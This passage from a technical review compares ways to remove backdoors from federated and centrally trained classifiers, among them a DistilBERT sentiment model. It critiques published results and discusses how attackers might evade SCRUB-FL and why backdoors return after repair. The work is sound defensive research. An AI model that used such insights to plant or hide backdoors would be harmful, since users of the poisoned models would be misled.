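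| State of the model | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | GTSRB, AlexNet | IMDB, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 84.1 / 96.2 | 78.8 / 86.9 | 99.7 / 96.0 | 92.4 / 100 |
| After subtraction | 32.9 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 5.6 |
| After distillation | 84.8 / 2.2 | 79.4 / 4.4 | 99.2 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 7.5 |
| Retrained without the attacker | 84.3 / 3.8 | 77.8 / 4.9 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 8.9 |
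| Distilled into a new model | 78.6 / 1.7 | 68.4 / 14.7 | 98.3 / 7.5 | 88.1 / 12.3 |

An ASR of zero straight after subtraction means little when the model gets only 11% of traffic signs right. The figures after distillation are much more impressive, since the model matches one retrained without the attacker and takes a fraction of the resources to produce. But Wu and colleagues go too far when they write that subtraction guarantees complete removal of the backdoor. Honest clients trained on models that the attacker had already influenced, so their updates may have preserved some of the backdoor, and the argument doesn't rule this out. The experiments suggest that this wasn't a problem when there was one attacker and the server knew its identity.

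When there are several attackers, the server has to find more than one of them. In a test on MNIST, four clients each planted one part of a trigger. The whole trigger still activated the backdoor after the server removed one client, and the backdoor disappeared only after the server removed two. Finding several attackers could be difficult, because tracing methods often miss those who are active in only a few rounds.

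The last row of the table may be more useful to a server that can't identify the attackers. In that row, the student starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs, so there is nothing to subtract. With VGG16, accuracy fell by 5.5 points and the ASR was 1.7%. With MobileNet, accuracy fell by more than 10 points and the ASR was 14.7%. The attack on CIFAR-10 made the model label trucks as cars, which a weak model might do anyway, so part of that 14.7% may be ordinary error. A server could reasonably accept such a loss if the alternative is to discard the federated model. It would need roughly 4,500 images if the 50,000 training images were split equally among the ten clients and the server, but it wouldn't have to label them.

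In the same experiments, the nine honest clients continued to train the backdoored model on their own clean data, without subtraction. The ASR was still 94.3% with VGG16 and 100% on the film reviews. Together, nine clients have far more clean data than any server is likely to collect, but even that much doesn't remove a backdoor if the fine-tuning is too gentle.

Wu and colleagues also compare their method with other repairs, including the client-run pruning described above. On CIFAR-10, they report that their method lowers ASR by 94.0 points and client-run pruning lowers it by 54.9. But all their figures for client-run pruning are identical to those in the 2020 paper, where client data were less evenly distributed and four of the ten clients in the CIFAR-10 test were attackers. They appear to have taken the figures from that paper, and if so, the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

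Distillation tolerates some contamination. Wu and colleagues mixed triggered digits into the unlabelled MNIST images and repeated the test ten times at each contamination rate. When fewer than 10% of the images were triggered, the repaired model was clean in every run. This is encouraging for a set that ten hospitals contribute to, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and the same threshold may not hold for medical scans.

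Labels can correct a backdoored model when the clean data contains a naturally occurring trigger. CIFAR-10, for example, has 21 pictures of the kind of striped car that an earlier attack used as a trigger. In a labelled clean set, such a picture helps the repair because its label is "car". In distillation it does harm, because the student learns from the backdoored teacher, which classifies the picture as "bird". The harm is small because only about one picture in 2,900 is of this kind.

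### Sixty labelled images and ten thousand unrelated ones

*Detoxification of Poisoned Recognition Models by Fine-tuning with Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Takano and Nakamura, 2025) presents a method that uses a handful of labelled images and many unlabelled out-of-distribution images, which needn't show any of the model's classes. The server can collect the unlabelled images almost anywhere.

The attack in their experiment differed from a backdoor because it needed no trigger. The attacker slightly altered pictures of one class so that the model would classify them as another, but kept the original labels. The trained model then confused the two classes on ordinary pictures. When one of five clients attacked a CIFAR-10 model this way, the model's accuracy was 66.48%.

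To repair it, Takano and Nakamura took pictures from CIFAR-100. They picked 60 that resembled the ten CIFAR-10 classes, six for each, and labelled them by hand. Another 9,940 served as unrelated images. A picture that belongs to no class should get no confident answer, so the simplest version of the method trains the model to give all ten classes equal probability on these. A refined version lets the labelled pictures influence this target:

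$$\hat z_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ji}\, y_i}{\sum_i a_{ji}}, \qquad a_{ji} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(u_j)-h(x_i)\rVert^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

Here $u_j$ is an unrelated picture, $x_i$ is a labelled one with label $y_i$, and $h$ gives the features that the model extracts from a picture. The label $y_i$ counts more when $x_i$ is more similar to $u_j$. With a large $\varepsilon$, all labels count equally and the target becomes equal probabilities again.

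The best result was 78.46%, a gain of 11.98 points. Most of the gain came from the simpler choice of retraining only the final layer. With just the 60 labelled pictures, this gave 76.88%, while fine-tuning the whole model on the same pictures gave 70.52%. The unrelated pictures alone, with no labels, gave 77.88%. Takano and Nakamura tried 19 values of $\varepsilon$ and reported test accuracy for each, so the best figure is slightly inflated, but all 19 were above 76.8%.

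Takano and Nakamura did not measure an ASR because their experiment had no trigger. Their method may not work on backdoors, since it assumes that the damage is mostly in the final layer. In *BadNets*, the backdoor in a traffic-sign detector still lowered accuracy on triggered signs after the researchers retrained the final layers. Takano and Nakamura's experiment does suggest that a server with only 60 pictures from a mismatched dataset will do better if it changes little of the model, but removing a persistent backdoor may require changing much of it.

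### Generated samples that resemble the trigger

SCRUB-FL, a method by Wehbi and colleagues, uses the clients' data to find out what the trigger looks like. During training, each client searches its own images for suspicious ones. Within each class, it flags images whose features lie unusually far along the main direction in which the class varies, since triggered images tend to share a feature that the others lack. It also splits each class into two groups by how the images activate the model and flags the smaller group. The client then trains a small image generator on all the flagged images and sends the generator to the server with its usual update.

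The server averages the generators. When training is over, it produces 1,000 images with the result, which should look something like triggered images, and trains the global model on a combined loss:

$$\mathcal L = 3\,\mathcal L_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal L_{\text{preserve}}$$

The first term is low when the model gives all classes equal probability on the generated images, and the second is low when it classifies 500 clean images correctly. The model should therefore lose the link between trigger and target without losing its ordinary abilities.

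Wehbi and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 20% to 40% of them malicious, and three kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 98.39% to 4.04%, and accuracy was 77.88%, compared with 81.67% for the undefended model. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 99.08% to 3.88% and accuracy from 96.18% to 91.23%. The defense seems to have removed these backdoors almost completely, since an ASR of 4% is about as low as the error rates in the unsuccessful attacks of Fenaux and colleagues.

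The method assumes that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the procedure, including the search for suspicious images and the training of the generator. Wehbi and colleagues justify this by reasoning that a client would want to avoid detection and can't see which images the software has flagged. But someone who controls a phone can usually change the software on it. Such an attacker could send a generator that produces harmless pictures. Because the server takes a plain average of the generators, the attacker could also multiply that generator's parameters to outweigh the others, as in model replacement. An attacker who scales the ordinary update breaks the same assumption.

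The generators also raise a privacy problem. The smaller of the two groups in each class is always treated as suspicious, so even an honest client trains a generator on some of its private photographs and sends that generator to the server. Wehbi and colleagues say that the generator encodes only the general characteristics of the images, but generators can reproduce pictures from their training data, especially when they are trained on only a few. Paying a photographer for labelled photographs would intrude less on clients' privacy.

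Wehbi and colleagues hoped to do without clean data, but SCRUB-FL still needs 500 clean images, which they took from the test set. When they removed each of the two searches for suspicious images in turn, the ASR stayed below 10%. They didn't remove the generator or fine-tune the same model on the 500 clean images alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the generated images and how much from the clean ones.

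## How to run the repair: fine-tuning, learning rates and gradient clipping

A server with a few hundred or a few thousand clean images can train the global model on them. This sometimes removes a backdoor completely and sometimes barely affects it. The outcome depends largely on how far the training moves the weights. The server controls this mainly through the learning rate, which scales each training step.

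### Why clean images can erase a backdoor, and why they often don't

One step of training changes the weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is the model's loss on a small batch of clean images. Each step goes against the gradient $\nabla\ell$ to lower this loss. No clean image contains the trigger, so no step is aimed at the backdoor. But the backdoor and the ordinary task share weights. A step that improves the model's answers on ordinary road signs also disturbs the combination of weights that turns a yellow square into "speed limit", and no example in the clean set rewards the model for restoring it. If the weights move far enough, the backdoor disappears, much as a network that learns a new task tends to forget an old one.

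Ordinary fine-tuning often doesn't change the model's weights enough to remove a backdoor. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient on the score of an image's correct class has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. The gradient is therefore 0.90 when the model gives the correct class a 10% probability, which is 90 times the 0.01 it would be at 99%. A backdoored model already classifies ordinary images well, so most of the clean set produces very small gradients.

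Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, looked for this effect in the weights. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on data in which 10% of the images carried a blended trigger, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean training images (5% of the training set) for 100 passes. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and benign accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%. Fine-tuning only slightly changed the weight norm, the overall size of a neuron's weights, for most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer.

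A neuron's weights could change a lot while their norm stays the same, so the norms alone don't show how much fine-tuning changed the weights. But Zhu and colleagues also found that the gradients were small for all the neurons. The gradients were no larger for the neurons that reacted most strongly to the trigger, so fine-tuning didn't tend to change those neurons more than the rest.

A federated server starts from a somewhat better position because its clean images are new to the global model. In that experiment, the clean images came from the model's own training data, which it had already fitted. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Fenaux and colleagues, models trained without robust aggregation misclassified roughly one test image in six before repair. The server's first fine-tuning steps are therefore likely to be larger, but the advantage probably doesn't last, because a network can memorise 2,000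 images quickly.

Plain fine-tuning works on some backdoors, but it is hard to predict which. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested it on two groups of CIFAR-10 models with BadNets triggers, and it lowered the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 models of one group but in only one of the eight in the other. The groups differed in network type and the share of poisoned images, among other things. A published success with plain fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another model, even against the same kind of trigger.

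### Making the gradient larger

The length of a step is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, so a server can increase either. Zhu and colleagues increase the gradient with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that other researchers developed to help models perform better on new data. Across ten attacks, they had noticed that the neurons most affected by the trigger tended to have large weight norms. Before each step, they therefore shift the weights temporarily to a nearby point where the clean loss is higher, and they shift large weights further than small ones:

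$$\delta_i = \rho\,\frac{w_i^2\,v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 v_j^2}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla\ell(w+\delta)$$

Here $v$ is the gradient at the current weights, $v_i$ is its component for the weight $w_i$, and $\delta_i$ is the shift in that weight. $\rho$ sets the overall size of the shift. If two weights have the same gradient and one is twice as large as the other, the larger one shifts four times as far. At the shifted point the model does worse on the clean images, so the gradient is larger, especially for the neurons with large weights. The step still starts from the original weights. Each step requires a second gradient computation.

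Fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons before fine-tuning, may work for a similar reason. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images. Each cell gives benign accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 91.8 / 93.8 | 90.3 / 1.7 | 91.8 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 1.6 |
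| Blended trigger | 93.4 / 97.7 | 92.5 / 82.2 | 92.6 / 8.3 | 92.4 / 4.9 |
| Low-frequency trigger | 93.0 / 99.1 | 92.4 / 93.9 | 92.1 / 21.3 | 91.1 / 3.8 |
| Clean-label attack | 84.6 / 99.9 | 90.4 / 10.8 | 90.7 / 78.7 | 90.7 / 3.5 |
| Average of ten attacks | 91.2 / 95.7 | 91.8 / 38.8 | 92.1 / 21.7 | 92.1 / 2.5 |

When Zhu and colleagues pruned without fine-tuning, the ASR stayed above 97% for seven of the eight attacks, and accuracy fell by roughly nine points or more. The pruned neurons evidently weren't the ones that carried the backdoor. Yet fine-tuning worked much better after pruning than before it against the blended and low-frequency triggers. One plausible explanation is that pruning damages performance on the ordinary task, so the clean images produce large gradients again. Against the clean-label attack, however, pruning first made the result far worse.

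The methods also use the clean set differently. Plain fine-tuning uses the clean images only as training examples. The sharpness-aware version also uses them to find the direction in which to shift the weights. Fine-pruning uses them to choose which neurons to remove and then trains on them, though in the client-run version the clients choose the neurons. Fine-pruning can reduce accuracy when there are few clean images. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, but by only 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

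Sharpness-aware fine-tuning also seems to improve accuracy, from 91.2% to 92.1% on average. The gain comes from two attacks that had left their models at about 84.5%. In the other eight cases, accuracy fell by about half a point on average. Xu and colleagues explain that such gains are misleading because, on the CIFAR-10 network that both papers use, fine-tuning tends to bring a damaged or unfinished model to roughly the same accuracy wherever it starts. They traced some of the gains to BackdoorBench, a common toolkit for these experiments, which kept the learning rate constant throughout training for three of its sixteen attacks, so that fine-tuning merely finished the training. Models trained this way with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor, gained 1.84 points on average from three repair methods. Similar models trained with a falling learning rate lost 0.78 points.

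On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, the sharpness-aware method reduced the average ASR from 89.64% to 1.16%, but it also reduced accuracy from 56.35% to 52.18%. It still removed backdoors better than the other methods in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues tested it on centrally trained models, where the attacker only poisoned data or controlled a single training run. The method's focus on large weights may be a weakness in a federation, because a malicious client can penalize large weights in its own training.

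### Making the learning rate larger

The other way to lengthen the steps is to raise the learning rate. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tried ordinary fine-tuning at several rates in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. With the same small rate as in training, the ASR was still high after 100 passes. At 0.001 the backdoor faded gradually, and at 0.1 it was gone after one pass. But the higher rates reduced benign accuracy.

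*When the World Lies* (2026) reports the same trade-off for world models, learned simulators in which an agent practises. An agent trained in a poisoned world model scored 952.1 under ordinary conditions but 16.9 when the trigger appeared, even after the researchers had fine-tuned the model on clean data at a learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.003 the gap disappeared, with scores of 647.8 and 669.5. With less clean data, the higher rate also closed the gap but ruined the model, leaving scores of 52.0 and 59.4. The higher rate also damaged a clean world model. With the full clean data, its agent scored 957.1 after fine-tuning at the low rate and 155.7 at the high one.

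Sha and colleagues combined the two rates in a method they call super-fine-tuning. The learning rate starts at a low base, climbs steadily to a peak over a number of steps, and drops back to the base. If the fall takes as long as the rise, the rate at step $s$ of a cycle that lasts $L$ steps is

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\text{base}} + (\eta_{\text{peak}}-\eta_{\text{base}})\left(1-\left|\frac{2s}{L}-1\right|\right)$$

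Steps near the peak learning rate are meant to make the model forget the trigger, and those near the base to recover the ordinary task. In the first phase, which lasts about ten passes over the clean data, the learning rate cycles between a base of 0.0003 and a peak of 0.1. In the second phase, the cycles continue for the remaining passes with a peak of only 0.001, to reduce overfitting.

By default, Sha and colleagues used a clean version of the model's entire training set. On CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, ordinary fine-tuning on all of it left an ASR of 97.8% after 100 passes, while super-fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 8.1%. With 20% of the data, super-fine-tuning still removed most backdoors, and the ASR for the blended trigger was 4.4%, but with 10% it was 95.4%. Raising the first learning-rate peak from 0.1 to 0.3 fixed this in almost all cases, although accuracy on CIFAR-10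 fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. Even 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, which is a lot for a federated server.

The first version of *Hammer and Anvil* describes 1,000 passes of training followed by 500 passes of super-fine-tuning, but these numbers refer to different things in the original paper. There, the classifiers trained for 200 passes, and the 1,000 passes belong to a separate experiment on an image encoder that ordinary fine-tuning was enough to repair. The 500 is a number of iterations, or single steps. It is probably the length of a cycle rather than the whole run, since 100 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 256 take about 19,600 steps.

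This makes a large difference with a small clean set. If the server has 2,000 images and uses batches of 256, one pass takes eight steps and the whole first phase takes only 80. With a cycle of 500 steps, the rate would get less than a third of the way to its peak before the phase ended. The server should shorten the cycle so the rate reaches its peak several times. Fewer steps per pass may also partly explain why the 10% set needed a higher peak.

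### Why the high rate collapsed federated models

Fenaux and colleagues found that unmodified super-fine-tuning destroyed the accuracy of their federated CIFAR-10 models without removing the backdoor. They attribute this to the method's dependence on the learning rate used in training, which makes the original settings hard to apply to other models.

An example with one weight shows how a high learning rate can wreck a model. Suppose the loss is $15w^2$, which has its minimum at $w=0$ and gradient $30w$. At a rate of 0.1, every step multiplies the weight by $1-0.1\times 30=-2$, so a weight that starts at 0.8 moves to −1.6, then 3.2, then −6.4. Each step overshoots the minimum and lands where the gradient is even larger. At a rate of 0.0003, the weight would approach 0 without overshooting, but very slowly. A real network has millions of weights, and overshooting in the steepest directions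 can destabilize the whole model. A federated model may be especially vulnerable because the server's images are new to it, so its gradients start out larger.

Destroying a model's accuracy does not necessarily remove the backdoor. A collapsed model may predict the same label for every image, and if that is the attacker's label, the ASR is 100%.

Gradient clipping limits the damage by capping the length of the gradient before the step:

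$$\bar v = v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert v\rVert}\right), \qquad w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\bar v$$

Clipping turns the gradient $v$ into $\bar v$. If the length $\lVert v\rVert$ exceeds the threshold $C$, clipping shortens the gradient to length $C$ without changing its direction. Otherwise, $\bar v = v$. With clipping, no step at learning rate $\eta$ can be longer than $\eta C$, which is 0.5 at the peak rate of 0.1 with a threshold of 5. Without clipping, a gradient of length 40 would move the weights by 4 at that rate.

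With a threshold of 5, the weight in the example goes from 0.8 to 0.3, then alternates between −0.2 and 0.3. Clipping keeps the weight from diverging at the high learning rate, but the weight settles only when the cycle lowers the rate. The low part of the cycle is therefore still necessary to get an accurate model at the end.

Some federated models don't need gradient clipping during repair. On MNIST, Fenaux and colleagues doubled all three learning rates and repaired Krum-trained models without it.

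### The steps of clipped super-fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues call the combination clipped super-fine-tuning (CSFT). The server needs the finished global model $w$, the clean set $f$ and a clipping threshold $C$. The original rates (0.0003 for the base, 0.1 and 0.001 for the peaks) are a reasonable place to start, and Fenaux and colleagues normally train for 100 passes. The procedure is then:

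1. Save a copy of $w$ so that a failed repair can be undone.
2. Shuffle the clean set and divide it into batches.
3. For each batch, take the learning rate $\eta$ from the cycle with the peak of 0.1.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the batch and shorten it to $C$ if it is longer.
5. Subtract $\eta$ times the clipped gradient from the weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for about ten passes, lower the peak to 0.001, and continue until the last pass or until accuracy stops changing.
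7. Return the final weights, written $T(w,f)$.

Nearly all of the possible change to the weights comes in the first ten passes. With 2,000 images, batches of 256, a clipping threshold of 5 and short cycles, those passes contain 80 steps at an average learning rate of about 0.05, so they can move the weights by at most 20. The remaining 90 passes contain 720 steps, but their average rate is 0.00065, so they can add only about 2.3. If the backdoor is still strong after the first ten passes, the rest are unlikely to remove it.

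The server doesn't have to accept the new weights in full. It can blend them with the old ones:

$$w' = (1-g)\,w + g\,T(w,f)$$

where $w'$ is the model that the server will use and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $g=0$ the server keeps the backdoored model, and with $g=1$ it adopts the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 0.90 before repair and 0.50 afterwards, $g=0.5$ gives 0.70. A smaller $g$ keeps more of what the clients taught the model, but also more of the backdoor, and the ASR need not fall in proportion to $g$. The two models share a starting point, which helps, but the high learning rate may have taken them too far apart to average well. The server can check the accuracy of the blend on clean images that it has held back. It can't check the ASR without knowing the trigger.

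The server should repair the model after the clients have finished training, because a backdoor returns easily. Sha and colleagues reduced the ASR of a CIFAR-10 model from 95.4% to 7.3% and then trained it on poisoned data again. The ASR rose back to 93.5% in two passes, whereas a model that had never had a backdoor needed seven to reach a similar level. Some trace of the backdoor apparently survives even a successful repair, so attackers would need less training to restore it if the server sent the repaired model back to the same clients.

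### Testing the clipping threshold

Fenaux and colleagues tested several clipping thresholds on CIFAR-10 models, using 2,000 clean images and no robust aggregation during training. When one of the 20 clients was malicious, thresholds of 5 and 10 removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, while the model collapsed without clipping.

The success against one attacker may be fragile. In the main comparison, which used a threshold of 2 for the same number of images, CSFT alone left an average ASR of 87.47% when one client had planted a pixel trigger and 17.51% when the trigger was blended. A lower threshold makes CSFT more like ordinary fine-tuning, so 2 may have been too low for the pixel trigger. If so, the main comparison makes fine-tuning alone look less effective against a single attacker than it can be. But a threshold of 5 didn't help in the version with 500 images, where the ASR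 for the pixel trigger was 83.41%, so the threshold is probably not the whole explanation.

With eight malicious clients, no threshold in the test removed the backdoor, so adjusting the threshold alone isn't enough, at least with 2,000 images and these learning rates. But the result doesn't depend only on the number of attackers. CSFT brought the ASR below 50% when eight clients used Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning of a centrally trained model. In a federated model, that attack was easier to remove than the one in the threshold test.

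## How many clean samples repair a centrally trained model

When no clipping threshold removes a backdoor with 2,000 clean images, the server can try more images or a better method. Most experiments that vary the size of the clean set use centrally trained models. One party trains the model on a dataset that an attacker has partly poisoned, and a defender receives the finished model and a small clean set. Some methods can remove a backdoor with 1% of the training data, but the repaired model may be much less accurate. Fine-tuning needed half a million images to remove the backdoor from one ImageNet classifier.

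### Working out what the trigger does inside the model

Plain fine-tuning never aims at the backdoor. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, aim at it without knowing the trigger. They look at a model's features, the numbers it computes just before it scores the classes. A trigger shifts these features a little, and the shift is enough to move almost any image into the attacker's class. For each class $k$, they therefore calculate the smallest single shift $s$ that would put every clean image in that class:

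$$s_k=\arg\min_{s}\ \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top\big(h(x_i)+s\big)\ \ge\ 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

Here $h(x_i)$ stands for the features of clean image $x_i$, and $w_k$ for the final layer's weights for class $k$. Backdoor training pulls the boundary of the attacker's class towards ordinary images, so that class should need an unusually short shift. In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets trigger, the attacker's class had a shift 2.35 standard deviations shorter than average, while the next shortest was 0.44 below average. In a model without a backdoor, the shortest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below average.

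The defender then fine-tunes the model on the clean set with the loss

$$\ell\big(g(h(x_i)),y_i\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(g(h(x_i)+s_p),y_i\big)$$

where $g$ is the final layer and $p$ is the suspected class. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second trains the model to give the right answer even when something shifts its features towards $p$. A larger $\beta$ lowers the ASR but also lowers accuracy.

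Iwahana and colleagues tested this against six attacks with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, 1% lowered the average ASR from 98.95% to zero, but accuracy fell from 94.23% to 70.17%. With 5%, accuracy was 93.94% and the average ASR was 2.39%. They conclude that 5% is enough in practice.

More data didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the ASR for the BadNets trigger rose from 3.53% with 1% of the data to 10.88% with 5% and 14.18% with 10%, which seems to contradict the claim that the ASR is nearly zero at every size. This may be because the shift has to work for every clean image. Adding images can only lengthen it, and a few unusual ones may pull it away from the real trigger's effect. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was highest with 5% of the data and lower with 10% for all six attacks. Fifty passes over twice as many images take twice as many training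 steps, so the larger set may have needed gentler settings.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea. It represents each class by a prototype, roughly the average of its clean images' features, and draws a vector from each prototype to the prototype of the attacker's class. Fine-tuning adds a penalty that is large when an image's features lie on the side of its own prototype that faces the attacker's class. The paper assumes a clean set of about 5% of the training data and reports the first successful defence against semantic triggers, here sunglasses, tattoos and masks on celebrities' faces.

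This method depends directly on the number of images per class, because the error of an average over $n$ images shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If features vary equally in both datasets, prototypes from 25 images per class (5% of CIFAR-100) have about three times the error of those from 250 (5% of CIFAR-10).

### Earlier tests, from 20% down to one image per class

In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used as few as ten clean images to repair a model. Their method searches for small changes to clean images that make the backdoored model and the model under repair give the same wrong answer. It then trains the model under repair to answer correctly, or at least differently from the backdoored model. Any trigger that still works after repair must fool both models in the same way, so removing all their shared mistakes would also remove the backdoor.

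That argument fails if the trigger changes an image by more than the search allows. Wei and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 0.2. Their method worked against a warping attack called WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the average trigger size was 0.172. It failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the average was 0.348, and more clean images would not have fixed this.

Attention-graph distillation starts by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model on the clean set. It then trains the original so that each layer responds to the same parts of an image as in the copy, and so that those responses relate across layers in the same way. Tests on CIFAR-10 used clean sets of between 1% and 20% of the training data.

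Contrastive repair first reconstructs a likely trigger and adds it to clean images. It then pulls the features of each triggered image towards those of the same image without the trigger, and away from the features the backdoored model produced for the triggered image. With 1% of CIFAR-10, this greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for a BadNets trigger but lowered accuracy, because the reconstruction was poor with so few images. Plain fine-tuning on the same 1% barely reduced the ASR.

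Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, used one image per class. They also reconstruct the trigger, and then measure how much each neuron contributes to the ASR. Removing one neuron at a time can be misleading. Suppose either of two neurons can carry the backdoor alone. Removing one changes nothing, so neither looks guilty. Guan and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a neuron's average contribution over all orders of removal:

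$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[m\big(R_i(O)\cup\{i\}\big)-m\big(R_i(O)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $O$ is an order of removal, $R_i(O)$ is the set of neurons left after neuron $i$ is removed, and $m$ is the ASR of the network with a given set of neurons. In the example, each neuron contributes nothing if it is removed first and 100 points if it is removed second, so both get a value of 50. A real network has far too many orders to try, so Guan and colleagues sample them. They remove about 1% of the neurons and fine-tune briefly on the few images they have.

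The table gives accuracy, then ASR, in percent, and the size of each clean set as a share of the training data. The rows for latent-change reconstruction, attention-graph distillation and the plain fine-tuning tested alongside it are averages over six attacks. The rows for adversarial unlearning and contrastive repair show results for a BadNets trigger.

| Method and dataset | Before | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
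|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-change reconstruction, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 / 99.7 | | | 90.6 / 1.0 | 92.2 / 2.4 | 92.6 / 3.0 | |
| Latent-change reconstruction, GTSRB | 94.2 / 99.0 | | | 70.2 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 2.4 | 94.3 / 1.7 | |
| Latent-change reconstruction, Tiny ImageNet | 62.2 / 99.8 | | | 56.7 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 0.4 | 55.1 / 0.0 | |
| Shared adversarial unlearning, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 / 95.0 | 51.4 / 14.4 | 67.9 / 1.4 | 83.0 / 2.2 | 90.2 / 1.3 | | |
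| Attention-graph distillation, CIFAR-10 | 81.7 / 87.5 | | | 76.6 / 3.6 | 80.4 / 2.4 | 81.2 / 3.0 | 82.5 / 2.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | 81.7 / 87.5 | | | 76.0 / 7.8 | 79.3 / 6.3 | 80.8 / 6.7 | 82.2 / 4.4 |
| Contrastive repair, CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 99.6 | | | | 82.2 / 2.2 | | |
| Shapley pruning, GTSRB (43 images) | | | 0.1 points lower / 0.4 | | | | |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Wei and colleagues twice repaired a model backdoored with a low-frequency trigger, apparently using 2,500 images and the same settings each time, but accuracy was 90.32% in their main comparison and 87.19% in their comparison of data sizes.

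### Which fails first, accuracy or removal

With the more elaborate methods, shrinking the clean set usually lowers accuracy before it weakens backdoor removal. Wei and colleagues' BadNets model lost more than 23 points of accuracy with only 50 clean images, but its ASR was 1.41%. The GTSRB result with 1% of the data follows the same pattern. Plain fine-tuning can have the opposite problem and leave the backdoor in place, as it did in the contrastive tests.

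But the row for plain fine-tuning contradicts this, since fine-tuning with 500 images reduced the average ASR to 7.8% and lowered accuracy by more than five points. Both experiments used CIFAR-10, the same type of network and an initial learning rate of 0.1. In the contrastive tests, however, the learning rate fell to a tenth of that after about two passes through the clean set. With 500 images in batches of 64, two passes are 16 steps, compared with 314 for a clean set of 10,000. Some of the apparent shortage of images may therefore be a shortage of steps at a high learning rate, which the defender could fix by making more passes before lowering the rate.

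When clean data is scarce, an elaborate method can also become worse at removing the backdoor before it loses much accuracy. Mode connectivity repair looks for a path between two networks along which accuracy stays high, and picks a model partway along it. In the distillation tests, it kept accuracy at 79.88% with 1% of the data but left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 41.34%. With 20% of the data, the ASR was 7.01%. Because the method favors models with high accuracy, having too little clean data mainly weakens removal. Methods that force a change in the model's response to the trigger tend to lose accuracy instead.

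The defender can often trade accuracy for a lower ASR. Iwahana and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet and 2.0 for GTSRB, so they pushed by far the hardest to remove the backdoor on GTSRB, where accuracy fell the most at 1%. They attribute the loss to the complexity of the traffic-sign data, but a smaller $\beta$ might have kept more accuracy and left a higher ASR. Raising the peak learning rate in super-fine-tuning involved a similar trade-off.

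A low ASR also means less when accuracy has collapsed. With ten images and a blended trigger, Wei and colleagues got an ASR of 0.00% and an accuracy of 43.54%. That model apparently almost never gave the attacker's label to images of other classes. For the BadNets trigger, accuracy was 51.43% and the ASR was 14.38%. If the model's mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get about 5%. Some of the backdoor may therefore have survived, or the model may just have predicted that class more often than the others.

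Still, keeping a damaged model may be better than training a new one. In the distillation tests, classifiers trained on only 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reached 62% to 69%, depending on the network. Wei and colleagues' repaired models reached 67% to 74% with 50 images. The networks differ, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that even a repair that reduces accuracy can preserve something the defender couldn't have learned from its own data.

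The number of images also does not measure their variety. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images, an older form of attention distillation left an ASR of 91.08% for one trigger. The ASR fell to 5.14% when the researchers also trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. This is worth trying before buying more images.

### A backdoor that took half a million images to remove

Most of these attacks have one target class, but Schneider and colleagues tested a backdoor that could target any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs. To remove it by fine-tuning without losing more than two points of accuracy, they needed about 40% of the training data. That is 512,466 images, more than most defenders who rely on someone else's model would have.

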